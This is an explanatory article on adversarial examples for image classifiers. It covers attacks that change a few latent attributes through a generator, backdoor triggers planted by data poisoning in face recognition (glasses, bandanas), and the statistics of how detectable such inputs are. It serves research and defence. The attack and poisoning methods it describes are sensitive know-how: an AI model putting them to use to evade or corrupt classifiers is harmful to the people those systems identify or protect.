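# Adversarial inputs that change only a few latent attributes: why they can resemble genuine data, and how often they succeed

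## What are adversarial perturbations, triggers and latent attributes?

Adversarial machine learning studies attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. Its best-known subject is the adversarial example, an input altered so that a trained model misclassifies it even though its true label has not changed. Most early work on images added faint noise across all the pixels. Some later work instead changes a few recognisable properties, such as adding glasses or a smile to a face, and leaves the rest alone. The altered image visibly differs from the original but may still look like an ordinary photograph.

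A classifier is a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "male" or "female" for a photograph of a face. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) includes pictures in which adding glasses to a woman's face changes the classifier's label from "female" to "male". A person still sees a woman, so the correct label is still "female" and the altered picture is an adversarial example.

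### Noise with a size limit

A computer stores a digital image as a list of numbers, one for the strength of each colour at each pixel. The usual attack changes many of these numbers slightly. If x is the original image and δ the perturbation, the altered image is x′ = x + δ, and the attacker looks for a δ that changes the classifier's answer while ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Here ‖δ‖ is a norm, which measures the size of the perturbation, and ε is the limit on that size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of values changed. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, gives the example of a robin that a standard network recognises with 98.23% confidence. Setting ε to 4/255, so that no value moves by more than four steps on a scale from 0 to 255, is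 enough to make the network give a wrong label, and a person sees no difference.

The limit keeps the change out of sight and settles the true label without a human check, since an image that close to a photograph of a robin is still a photograph of a robin. An attacker who drops the limit has to hide the change and establish the true label some other way. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) defined an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image for which o(x) ≠ f(x), where o(x) is the label a human would give and f(x) is the classifier's. The image doesn't have to be an altered version of an existing one. Every small-noise example meets this definition, and so does the image of the woman in glasses, which the usual size limits would rule out because the frames change many pixels by large amounts.

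Researchers moved from the narrow definition to the wide one around 2018. Attacks on spam filters go back to 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found a general method for attacking neural networks, according to the taxonomy of attacks by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. For the next few years, work on images mostly kept to imperceptible noise, and researchers designed defences around the size limit, ε. Adversarial training adds perturbed images with their correct labels to the training data, while certified defences prove that no change below ε can alter the answer. Neither covers changes that aren't limited by ε, and Song and his co-authors exploited this gap in 2018. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argued that anyone who studies a set of rules for attackers in the name of security should give at least one realistic scenario in which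 those rules apply. Imperceptibility is hard to justify this way, because someone inspecting a suspicious photograph rarely has the original for comparison. *Light as Deception* (2025) credits this argument with leading to later attacks that alter lighting, colour or meaning and aim only to look unsuspicious. Since about 2023, many such attacks have used diffusion models, the technique behind current image generators.

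### Latent codes and attributes

A generative model turns a short list of numbers, called the latent code, into a realistic image, text or other data item. We write the code as z = (z₁, …, z_d) and the resulting image as g(z). A common design is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. The generator makes images from random numbers, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from genuine ones. The discriminator's outputs are used to improve the generator. After a GAN has been successfully trained on faces, nearly any latent code drawn in the usual way produces a passable face, whereas choosing pixel values at random almost always produces static.

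That difference is the idea behind the data manifold. A colour photograph of 200 by 200 pixels consists of 120,000 numbers, but faces vary in far fewer ways, such as pose, lighting, age and hair. Genuine photographs therefore lie on or near a low-dimensional set, the manifold, within the space of possible images. An input on or near the manifold is called on-manifold, and one away from it is called off-manifold. Pixel noise generally pushes an image off the manifold, while a generator's output stays close to it if the generator has learned the manifold well. Joshi and colleagues claim only that their model's possible outputs approximate the manifold. To edit an existing photograph through a GAN, one must first find a latent code that reproduces it. The reproduction is imperfect, so the edited face may differ from the photograph in small ways unrelated to glasses. *Latent Geometric Chords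 for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) lists these reconstruction errors among the weaknesses of an earlier GAN-based attack.

An attribute is a coordinate or direction of the latent code that controls one recognisable property. Raising the value of the glasses attribute, for example, adds glasses to the face. In an attribute-constrained perturbation, the attacker changes k of the d attributes and holds the other d − k at their original values. With k = 1, the attacker can change only one attribute, such as glasses. Joshi and colleagues also used a generator with 13 adjustable attributes and let the attack alter five or six of them, so k is 5 or 6 and d is 13. (In their paper, d is instead the number of values in the image.) The value of k limits how many attributes change, but not how much each one changes. Changing a single number in the latent code can change the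 pixels a great deal, so a limit on k is hard to compare directly with a limit on pixel changes.

Attributes are not as separate as this section has assumed so far. A latent code is entangled when changing one attribute also changes others. Joshi and colleagues found models with several attributes hard to train for this reason, and remark that in practice semantic attributes cannot be perfectly decoupled. If glasses appear mostly on older men in the training photographs, a push along the glasses direction may also add wrinkles and a heavier jaw, so an attack that nominally changes one attribute changes three. If the classifier is meant to distinguish men from women, the picture may also have drifted towards showing a man, and the answer "male" is then not clearly an error. A reported success could therefore partly be a change of the true label, and only human judges can rule that out.

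### Two uses of "trigger"

A trigger is a pattern or attribute that causes a wrong response when it appears in an input. Researchers use the word for two quite different situations, and they have used glasses as the trigger in both.

In a test-time attack, which security researchers also call evasion, the attacker exploits an error that a normally trained model already makes. The woman in glasses is one example, and the printed eyeglass frames that Sharif and colleagues used to fool face recognition in 2016 are another. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that an optimisation procedure set the frames' colours, while a glasses-shaped mask restricted the changes to the pixels inside it. NIST uses the term "trigger object" even for these attacks, in which nobody has tampered with the training.

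A backdoor is a response that someone plants in a model during training and that appears only when the trigger is present. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added images containing a chosen pattern to a face-recognition system's training data and labelled them all as one target person. In their physical version, the pattern was a pair of ordinary reading glasses. The system then identified different people wearing that pair as the target, but a different pair had no such effect. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) repeats the experiment with sunglasses and reports that the system still correctly recognises people without them, which makes a backdoor hard to notice in routine testing.

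Training the same network again on clean data would distinguish a backdoor from a test-time weakness. The backdoor would be gone, but weaknesses of the test-time kind would very likely remain, perhaps in slightly different places. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control over both the training data and the test inputs. Once the model is in use, however, the attacker doesn't have to search for an input that works and can present the trigger by putting on the glasses.

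NIST stipulates that a backdoor trigger must be rare in normal operation, since otherwise innocent users would keep setting it off. Glasses in general are far too common to meet this requirement, but a particular pair can be rare enough. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) try to uncover natural-looking triggers of this narrower sort, such as green sunglasses or a red hat. Other experimenters, however, have chosen objects that anybody might wear. The triggers in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) include a bandana and clip-on earrings.

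### Success, poisoning and access

The attack success rate is the share of altered inputs that the model gets wrong in the way the attacker wants. If an attacker adds glasses to 200 faces and the classifier mislabels 120 of them, the rate is 60%. Any wrong label counts as a success in an untargeted attack, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the label the attacker chose in advance. Targeted attacks are harder when there are thousands of possible names, but there is no difference between the two kinds when there are only two labels.

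Studies count successes differently. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing altered images on people, excludes pictures that the model already got wrong, because an attacker could leave those unchanged and claim a success. Song and colleagues, in their test against certified defences, started from images that all fooled the classifier by construction and reported the share that human raters assigned to the intended class. Both methods are sensible, but a figure of 85% under one is a poor guide to the result under the other.

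Backdoor attacks have a second measure, the poisoning rate, which is the share of the training data that the attacker has altered or relabelled. Chen and colleagues needed about 50 poisoned samples for a pattern such as glasses, against some 600,000 clean ones, a rate of less than 0.01%.

A success rate also depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access sees the model's internals, including its parameters, and can calculate which small change in the glasses attribute raises the error fastest. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's answers. Some systems return a confidence score, so the attacker can tell, for example, that thicker frames lowered the model's confidence in "female" from 95% to 70%. Others return only the label, so the attacker sees no change until the label flips. Grey-box access covers everything in between, such as knowing the network's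 design but not its parameters. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it is tested against, and is generally a fairer test of that defence. The attack of Joshi and colleagues is white-box, while the poisoning by Chen and colleagues required no knowledge of the model or of the clean training data.

### What it means to resemble legitimate data

Claims that an altered input "looks genuine" conflate at least three properties: a person accepts it as genuine, an automatic detector passes it, and it is statistically likely under the distribution of genuine data.

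Acceptance by a person can mean two things. Fazlija and colleagues require both that people give the altered image the same label as the original and that they rate it as hardly more "modified" than genuine images, within a stated tolerance. The first glasses made by Sharif and colleagues show why both are needed. Nobody would mistake the wearer for someone else, but the team later judged the frames conspicuous. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) reports that the team trained a generator on pictures of real frames to get more natural patterns. A detector built to find faint noise across a whole image might well have missed the conspicuous frames.

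The robin with its invisible noise is the opposite case. It looks genuine to a person, but cameras do not produce noise that matches a particular network's weaknesses, so the image is extremely unlikely to occur as a genuine photograph. Detectors differ in whether they catch it. NIST reports that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods, so passing a detector is weak evidence that an input is statistically ordinary.

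Likelihood and human judgement can also disagree about inputs that nobody has tampered with. Fazlija and colleagues point out that ImageNet, the standard collection of test photographs, contains old pictures that are typical of their source but may look odd to modern viewers because of their low resolution and uneven lighting. Other pictures are rare but look normal. *ByeGlassesGAN* (2020) notes that face collections contain considerably fewer faces with glasses than without, so adding glasses makes a photograph less likely under the distribution, although viewers would not find it odd. A detector that flags rare inputs would therefore flag genuine wearers as well as attackers. If the generator leaves a smear where the frame meets the ear, the picture may also look wrong to a careful viewer. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022), which altered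 faces through a GAN, shows failures that began with artefacts of the GAN.

Inputs that are each likely on their own can be unlikely as a group. If one in ten genuine visitors wears glasses, a guard learns almost nothing from one photograph of a visitor in glasses, but he would learn a great deal from a hundred in a row, even if each photograph were flawless. For many inputs, we therefore need to compare the whole distribution of altered inputs with the whole distribution of genuine ones. The total variation distance between them, a number from 0 to 1, determines how well the best possible detector can separate the two.

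## Why can changing few attributes make an input harder to detect?

Changing a few attributes can escape detection because the result may also occur in genuine data, such as a photograph of somebody in glasses. But changing fewer attributes doesn't always make an input harder to detect. One attribute pushed to an extreme value can stand out more than hundreds changed slightly, and changing a second attribute sometimes makes the first change less conspicuous. We can use the total variation distance (TV) to see when limiting the number of changed attributes helps, because TV doesn't depend on how good today's detectors are. The worked numbers that follow are illustrations from a simplified model, not measurements.

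### The best possible detector

TV is the largest gap between the probabilities of the same event under two distributions. In the guard example, one in ten genuine visitors wears glasses. If an attacker always adds glasses, and the altered photographs otherwise look just like those of genuine wearers, the event "wears glasses" has probability 0.1 among genuine photographs and 1 among altered ones. No other event has a larger gap, so TV is 0.9.

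If the guard sees equal numbers of both kinds and flags everyone in glasses, he is right about all the altered photographs and 90% of the genuine ones, so his overall accuracy is 95%. No other rule does better, because the highest possible accuracy with equal numbers is (1 + TV)/2. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, derives this for telling human essays from machine-written ones, and the same argument applies to any kind of input. Let P(x) be the probability of input x among genuine inputs and Q(x) its probability among altered ones. The best rule assigns x to whichever source is more likely to produce it, so it errs only when x came from the other source. Input x therefore adds ½ min{P(x), Q(x)} to the error rate. The sum of these minima over all inputs is the overlap between the distributions, which equals 1 − TV, so the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV). *Lessons Learned from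 the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) proves the same bound for classifiers that separate a GAN's output from real data.

If TV is 0, the best detector is no better than a coin toss. Perfect detection needs a TV of 1, which means that no input could have come from both sources. A low TV protects the attacker against every possible detector. A high TV means only that a good detector exists, and finding it can take a lot of data. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) points out that more dimensions leave more room for two distributions to differ, but also raise the number of examples needed to learn the difference.

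The formula assumes equal numbers of attackers and genuine visitors, which is rarely realistic. If one visitor in a thousand is an attacker, a guard who flags everyone wearing glasses also flags about 100 of the 999 genuine visitors, so a flagged visitor has only about a 1% chance of being the attacker. Accuracy is a poor guide here. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* proves that when the two distributions are identical, the best possible accuracy equals the share of the more common class, so a guard who lets everyone in is 99.9% accurate. Assuming equal numbers avoids this problem and makes different attacks comparable, but the resulting accuracies are far from what a defender would see at a real checkpoint.

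### Why pixel noise is detectable in principle

Even faint pixel noise can raise the total variation distance (TV) to 1. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, give a simple example from EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. Certain background pixels have the same value in every genuine image. If an attack changes any of them, the resulting image has zero probability under the data distribution, and a detector could catch it by checking only those pixels.

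A similar argument applies to photographs, even though all their pixels vary. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) proves that a perfect discriminator exists when two distributions lie on low-dimensional surfaces that are separate, or that cross without matching over any large part. The surfaces are like two sheets of paper that almost touch, where every point still clearly belongs to one sheet or the other. Genuine images lie on one sheet, and noise moves them off it. Cameras also add random noise, which thickens the sheets, so for real photographs TV may come close to 1 without reaching it.

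The size of a change in pixels is therefore a poor guide to how detectable it is. In the example above, a pair of glasses changes thousands of pixels by large amounts and gives a TV of 0.9, while invisible noise can give 1. This is consistent with Carlini and Wagner bypassing ten detection methods, because those methods were not the best possible detector. The next section gives researchers' measurements of how far such images lie from the manifold.

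### A shift in the latent code

An attacker who alters images through a generator can stay on the data manifold. If the generator is perfect, it could have produced every altered image from some latent code, so the defender can only check whether that code is unusual.

This question is easy to answer under the model of image data in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018). In this model, a generator g turns a latent code z, drawn from N(0, I_d), into an image. Each of the code's d attributes therefore varies independently, following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose an attacker adds the same vector s to every code. The altered codes then follow N(s, I_d), which has the same shape but is centred at s. Suppose also that different codes give different images, so that an ideal detector could recover the code from the image.

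At a code z, the ratio of the altered density to the genuine one is exp(s·z − ‖s‖²/2). Here s·z is the sum s₁z₁ + … + s_d z_d, and ‖s‖ is the length of the shift, √(s₁² + … + s_d²). The altered source is the likelier one whenever s·z is greater than ‖s‖²/2. The best detector therefore needs only a single number, t = s·z/‖s‖, which measures how far the code lies in the direction of the shift. Among genuine codes t follows N(0, 1), and among altered codes it follows N(‖s‖, 1). The dividing line is halfway between the two centres, at ‖s‖/2. Codes of either kind fall on the correct side of it with probability Φ(‖s‖/2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x. Setting this accuracy equal to (1 + TV)/2 gives

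TV = 2Φ(‖s‖/2) − 1.

For small shifts, the formula agrees with an approximation in *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017), in which TV is about ‖s‖/√(2π), or 0.4 times the shift's length. At a length of 1, the approximation gives 0.40 and the exact formula gives 0.38.

An attacker who moves k attributes by δ standard deviations each makes a shift of length δ√k. The table shows the effect of several choices of k and δ, with d = 512.

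| Attributes moved | Standard deviations each | Length of shift | TV | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 69% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.68 | 84% |
| 16 | 1 | 4 | 0.95 | 98% |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | nearly 1 | nearly 100% |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.95 | 98% |
| 512 | 0.18 | 4 | 0.95 | 98% |

The first four rows show that if each changed attribute moves by one standard deviation, a change to one attribute is hard to detect and a change to a hundred is obvious. The best detector in the first row is 69% accurate, but when few photographs are altered, most of those it flags would be genuine. Among 10,000 photographs of which 100 are altered, it would flag 69 altered ones and about 3,050 genuine ones.

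Repeating the same change makes it easier to detect. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that a defender can detect even a small total variation distance (TV) by pooling enough independent samples from one source. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), which summarises that result, puts the number needed on the order of 1/TV². In the Gaussian model, sixteen photographs that all carry the same shift of one standard deviation are together as detectable as one photograph with a shift of four standard deviations.

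### Few large changes against many small ones

If the defender knows the direction of the shift, detectability depends only on the shift's length, not on how many attributes change. In the last two rows of the table, moving one attribute by 4 standard deviations is exactly as detectable as making a tiny change of the same overall length to all 512. Both are as detectable as moving 16 attributes by 1 standard deviation each. Changing fewer attributes helped in the first four rows only because δ stayed at 1 while k varied, so a smaller k made the shift shorter.

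In practice an attacker can't hold δ constant, because a change to fewer attributes usually has to be larger to fool the classifier. Suppose the classifier's score depends equally on 16 attributes and raising all of them by 1 flips the label. That shift has length 4. An attacker who can change only four attributes has to raise each by 4, for a length of 8, and an attacker limited to one has to raise it by 16. These longer shifts make the attack much easier to detect. When the score is a weighted sum of the attributes with fixed weights, restricting the attacker always lengthens the necessary shift, unless all the attributes with nonzero weight are permitted.

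Without a limit on how many attributes can change, the shift needed to alter a label can be short. Fawzi and colleagues prove that if a classifier assigns no single label to more than half of the images, over 80% of the images can each be given a different label by a change of length 2 or less in the latent code. That is small compared with the length of a typical code with 512 attributes, which is about 22.6. But the change may involve every attribute, and the theorem includes any change of label, even one that a person would agree with. The section on success rates discusses the drawback of confining the attack to fewer attributes.

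#### When the defender doesn't know the direction

So far we have assumed, in the defender's favor, that they know the direction of the shift. A defender who doesn't know it could check the largest value in the code or the sum of the squares of all the values.

The largest of 512 standard normal values is usually no more than about √(2 ln 512) ≈ 3.5. An attribute raised by 4 averages 4 and exceeds 3.5 about two times in three. A detector that flags any code with a value above 3.5 or below −3.5 catches about 74% of these altered codes and wrongly flags about 19% of genuine ones, for an accuracy of roughly 78%. This is still useful, though well below the 98% a defender can achieve by knowing which attribute was changed.

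Now spread the same length over all 512 attributes, some up and some down in a pattern the defender can't predict. Each moves by only 0.18, so the largest value hardly changes. The sum of squares averages 512 for genuine codes, with a standard deviation of 32, and the attack raises it by 16. That is half a standard deviation, and the best cut-off on this sum is right about 60% of the time. At equal length, then, the change to a single attribute is *easier* to find. (If the attacker moved all 512 attributes upwards, simply averaging them would give the attack away.)

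#### What the statistics of sparse signals add

Statisticians call this problem sparse signal detection, which means testing whether a few of many noisy measurements have shifted. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) explains which shifts are hardest to detect. Among shifts of the same total length, the hardest are spread evenly over the coordinates. If we instead fix the size of the largest single change, the hardest shift changes only one coordinate. Changing fewer attributes therefore makes an input harder to detect only when we fix the largest single change. I think this comparison is less useful than the first for studying attacks, because it lets the total change grow with the number of attributes changed.

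Collier, Comminges and Tsybakov (2015), in *Minimax estimation of linear and quadratic functionals on sparsity classes*, show how the length of a shift that can escape detection grows with the number of coordinates shifted. This length is on the order of √ln(1 + d) for one coordinate out of d, and d^(1/4) for √d coordinates or more. With d = 512, these values are 2.5 and 4.8. The theorem does not specify constant factors, so this difference is only suggestive, but at d = 1,000,000 the values are 3.7 and 32.

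The two simple tests can both miss the same change. If about ten of 512 attributes shift, each shift might be too small to stand out in the largest value, and the shifts might be too few to noticeably affect the sum. In *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, Donoho and Jin (2004) study a test that can detect such changes. The statistician John Tukey introduced the idea in 1976 with a story about a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level, although chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Higher criticism compares the number of extreme values with the number expected by chance at many thresholds, and looks for the largest excess.

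One of their simulations has a million values, a thousand of which have shifted by about 2.04 standard deviations. According to their theory, the most informative place to look for a shift this weak is around twice its size. About 23 of a million genuine values would exceed 4.07 by chance, and the shifted thousand add about 21 more. That excess is over four times the usual random variation, even though nobody could tell which of the 44 values had been shifted.

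Donoho and Jin prove that, as the number of measurements d goes to infinity, higher criticism works wherever a test designed using the number and size of the shifts would work. Checking only the largest value works equally well when fewer than about d^(1/4) values have shifted, or roughly 5 of 512. Fisher's method, which combines the evidence from all the values, fails when fewer than about √d have shifted, or roughly 23 of 512, and each shift is no larger than the usual maximum. These limits come from theory for very large d, so they are only a rough guide at 512.

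Ingster's earlier work, on which Donoho and Jin build, established a boundary below which no method can detect shifts that are both rare and small. In this regime, changing fewer attributes does make an input harder to detect. We can apply a bound from Collier and colleagues at d = 512. Suppose that the attacker picks k attributes at random for each input and raises each by δ. The chi-square divergence, a measure of difference, is then at most (1 − k/d + (k/d)e^(δ²))^k − 1, and TV is at most half its square root. With δ = 1, the best accuracy is at most 51.5% for one attribute, 56% for four and 79% for sixteen, compared with 69%, 84% and 98% for a known direction.

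An attack that changes one random attribute by an ordinary amount is therefore almost impossible to detect from a single image. But such a change probably won't fool the classifier. The attacker has to choose an attribute on which the classifier makes mistakes, and a defender with a copy of the classifier can look for the same weakness.

### What keeps an altered input ordinary

To pass as genuine, an altered input needs to be within the generator's range, have an ordinary value for each attribute, and preserve the correlations between attributes. Changing only a few attributes can make these conditions easier to meet, but it doesn't guarantee that any of them will be met.

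Staying within the generator's range removes the telltale signs of off-manifold noise, but the generator will also produce images from codes that no genuine image would have, such as one with an attribute at 15. Stutz and colleagues therefore added two more limits in their attack on learned manifolds. They let each of the ten numbers in their latent code change by at most 0.3 and kept the result between −2 and 2, which covers about 95% of a bell curve. The longest possible shift is then 0.3 × √10, or 0.95. If the codes were exactly Gaussian and every image received the same shift, the best detector would be right 68% of the time. The attack would be slightly harder to detect than moving one attribute by a full standard deviation, even though it could change all ten numbers.

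A change to a single attribute is harder to detect when the new value is common among genuine images. If altered images look exactly like genuine images with some property, TV equals the share of genuine images that lack the property. In the earlier glasses example, one person in ten wore glasses, so TV was 0.9. Adding a hat that one person in a thousand wears gives 0.999. Only adding a smile leaves the defender with much doubt, because if half of genuine photographs show one, TV is 0.5 and the defender's best accuracy is 75%.

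The value should also vary from image to image. An age attribute of 0.7 is unremarkable, but if an attacker sets it to exactly 0.7 every time, a detector that can read codes exactly would recognise it, because genuine codes almost never contain that exact value. The formula for TV doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that the attack moves the bell curve without narrowing it. According to *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians with the same mean* (2018), no closed form for TV is known in general when the Gaussians also differ in spread.

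When attributes are correlated, a strict limit on how many may change can make an input look less like genuine data. For example, an attack that adds a beard to a child's face and holds every other attribute fixed produces an unusual image, even though beards and children's faces are each common.

When attributes in the Gaussian model are correlated, we replace the ordinary length of the shift s with its Mahalanobis distance, Δ = √(sᵀΣ⁻¹s), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the genuine data. This distance is larger for changes that go against the usual correlations. *A numerical approximation method for the Fisher-Rao distance between multivariate normal distributions* (2023) explains that the comparison again reduces to N(0, 1) against N(Δ, 1), so TV is 2Φ(Δ/2) − 1.

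Suppose age and beard have a correlation of 0.8. Raising the beard attribute by one standard deviation with age held fixed gives Δ = 1/√(1 − 0.8²) = 1.67, and the best detector is right 80% of the time. Also raising age by 0.8 standard deviations, the usual difference in age for that much more beard, lowers Δ to 1 and the accuracy to 69%, so changing both attributes is harder to detect than changing only the beard.

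Entanglement can make an altered input more plausible. The coordinates of N(0, I_d) are uncorrelated, but the directions for recognisable properties such as age and beard may partly overlap. If they do, moving only along the beard direction also makes the face older, and an older bearded face is more plausible than a bearded child. A generator with perfectly separate controls would let the attacker add a beard to a child's face without changing its age.

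The same concern applies to data in which each number has a fixed meaning. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification while satisfying the known dependencies among the features. For instance, if one column of a table must be the sum of two others, changing only that column would be the sparsest attack, but anyone could detect it by adding the other two.

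### How far the model can be trusted

The calculations rest on Gaussian codes, a fixed shift and a perfect generator, and these assumptions are not equally serious.

The Gaussian assumption affects the numbers more than the conclusion. As Fawzi and colleagues mention, some generators instead draw each coordinate uniformly from the range −1 to 1. Moving one such coordinate by a standard deviation gives a TV of 0.29 rather than 0.38, because the attack pushes some codes outside the range, where no genuine code lies, and leaves the rest looking genuine. The results on sparse signals also hold more widely. Donoho and Jin found the same detection boundary for exponentially distributed noise, and Cai and Wu (2012) extended the theory far beyond the Gaussian case in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*.

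The assumption of a fixed shift is less realistic, because most attacks tailor the change to each image. Tailoring leaves the defender without a single direction to look for, but it can also leave a new trace. If the attack always stops as soon as the label flips, the altered images cluster just beyond the classifier's boundary, and a defender could look for an unusual number of images that close to it. TV could be lower or higher than the formula gives, depending on how the attacker chooses the changes.

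I would trust the assumption of a perfect generator least. The theorem about two sheets of paper applies to a generator's output as much as to noise. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, newly trained discriminators separated a GAN's images from real ones almost perfectly, even after the GAN had trained long enough for its images to look remarkably good. TV between generated and genuine images may therefore be close to 1 before the attacker changes any attribute. Stutz and colleagues likewise say that their generator's approximation of the manifold clearly limited the quality of their altered faces.

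Fawzi and colleagues' theorem on fooling classifiers allows for an imperfect generator. It requires only that the generator's output be close to genuine data in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the images of one distribution to turn it into the other. Two distributions that lie on separate, almost touching sheets of paper can be very close by this measure, but their TV is 1. A generator can therefore be accurate enough to find images that fool a classifier and still leave traces that a good detector could use. If it does leave traces, the Gaussian figures apply only where genuine inputs have passed through the same generator, so that both groups carry its traces.

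## How are such inputs found, and do they stay among genuine data?

Attackers find these inputs by searching for a change to a generator's latent code that fools the classifier. For simple images such as handwritten characters, the resulting images lie closer to genuine data than images with adversarial noise do. The evidence is weaker for photographs, because the generators reproduce them less faithfully. Many attacks labeled "semantic" change the whole latent code, or thousands of values inside the generator, rather than a few attributes.

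### The search as an optimisation problem

An encoder first turns the image x into a latent code z. The attacker changes the permitted attributes in whatever direction raises the classifier's error, trims any change that exceeds its limit, and uses the generator to turn the new code back into an image. They repeat this until the classifier gives a wrong answer, and then check that the true label is still the same. As an optimisation problem, the attacker looks for the list of changes ζ that maximises

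L(f(g(z + m ⊙ ζ)), y)

subject to |ζᵢ| ≤ η for every attribute i, z + m ⊙ ζ ∈ Z, and o(g(z + m ⊙ ζ)) = y.

Here ζ lists one proposed change for each of the d attributes. The mask m is a list of d zeros and ones, with a one for each of the k attributes that may change. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so a zero in the mask cancels the change to that attribute. If the attributes are glasses, age and smile, the mask (1, 0, 0) turns a proposed change of (0.3, −0.1, 0.2) into (0.3, 0, 0). The limit η caps the change to any one attribute, and Z is the range of ordinary codes, such as those with every value between −2 and 2.

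The generator g produces the image, the classifier f labels it, and the loss L measures how badly the classifier's output fits the true label y. The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. If the true label is "female", the loss is 0.05 when the classifier gives that label a probability of 95%, 0.36 at 70% and 2.3 at 10%.

With white-box access, the attacker can calculate how fast the loss rises with each attribute. The mask sets this rate to zero for the forbidden attributes, and the attacker moves the others a small step in the direction that increases the loss. Stutz and colleagues let every attribute change, take up to 40 such steps, and stop as soon as the predicted label changes.

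The attack in *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) needs only the classifier's answers. It tries random changes to one attribute, starting with very small ones, and widens the range until at least a tenth of the changes in it fool the classifier and the image still resembles the original closely enough. Because a tenth must succeed, the attack doesn't depend on an exact value.

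Choosing the mask, which sets the attributes that may change, is a separate problem because there is no gradient to follow from one mask to the next. With 20 attributes, there are 20 ways to choose one attribute and 15,504 ways to choose five. Researchers have mostly picked the attributes by hand or tried each one in turn.

The hardest condition to enforce is o(g(z + m ⊙ ζ)) = y, which means that a person would still give the image the label y. Human judgement has no formula, so each method instead uses a test that a computer can run, such as similarity to the original image. An attack can pass this test and still change the label a person would give.

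### Ordinary attacks leave the manifold

Nobody knows the exact manifold of real photographs, so it is hard to measure how far an altered photograph has moved from it. Stutz and colleagues therefore built FONTS, a dataset whose manifold is known. They took the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces and randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated each one to make images of 28 by 28 pixels. The letter, the typeface and six numbers for the transformation determine each image, so the program that draws the letters is a perfect generator.

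They also used three real datasets: EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities, which the classifier had to label male or female). Here they had to learn the manifold, which they did by training a separate generator for each class, such as one for the digit 5 and another for 6. Each generator was a VAE-GAN, which combines a GAN with a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE has an encoder network that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder network that rebuilds the image from that code.

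The ordinary attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. To measure how far a successful attack had moved a letter from the FONTS manifold, the team kept the letter and typeface fixed and searched for the transformation that gave the image closest to the adversarial one. The distance between these two images is the distance to the manifold. The closest image was almost always the original, so this distance was about equal to the length of the perturbation, ‖δ‖.

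The perturbation therefore left the manifold almost at right angles. If we treat the manifold as flat over short distances, a perturbation at an angle θ to it moves the input ‖δ‖ sin θ away from it. At 45 degrees, that distance would be 71% of ‖δ‖, and the nearest point on the manifold would no longer be the original letter.

For EMNIST, the team approximated the manifold near each image with a flat surface through the image and its 50 nearest neighbours. The distance from ordinary adversarial examples to this surface again roughly matched the length of the perturbation. Adversarial examples from the latent search were clearly closer to the surface, although this comparison used only 667 of them, against 3,837 ordinary ones.

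Stutz and colleagues offer an explanation for why an attack that follows the gradient immediately leaves the manifold. Near a typical image, a well-trained classifier has a loss close to zero everywhere on the manifold, so moving along the manifold barely raises the loss. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so it must be perpendicular to the manifold.

The right angle is weaker evidence for this explanation than it may seem, because random noise would leave the manifold at nearly the same angle. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 dimensions, while the FONTS manifold has six once the letter and typeface are fixed. On average, 6/784 of the squared length of a random direction therefore lies along the manifold, which corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees. The experiment shows that adversarial noise leaves the manifold, but not that it does so more than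 random noise would.

Stutz and colleagues point out that the EMNIST measurement also can't serve as a detector, because it requires both the original image and the altered one.

### Errors on the manifold

Classifiers also make mistakes on the manifold. Stutz and colleagues define an on-manifold adversarial example as an altered image x̃, made from an image with label y, that the classifier gets wrong (f(x̃) ≠ y) although y is still the most probable label (p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′). Here p(y | x̃) is the probability that a genuine image looking like x̃ has the label y. A 5 that has turned into a 6 doesn't count, even if the classifier's answer has changed.

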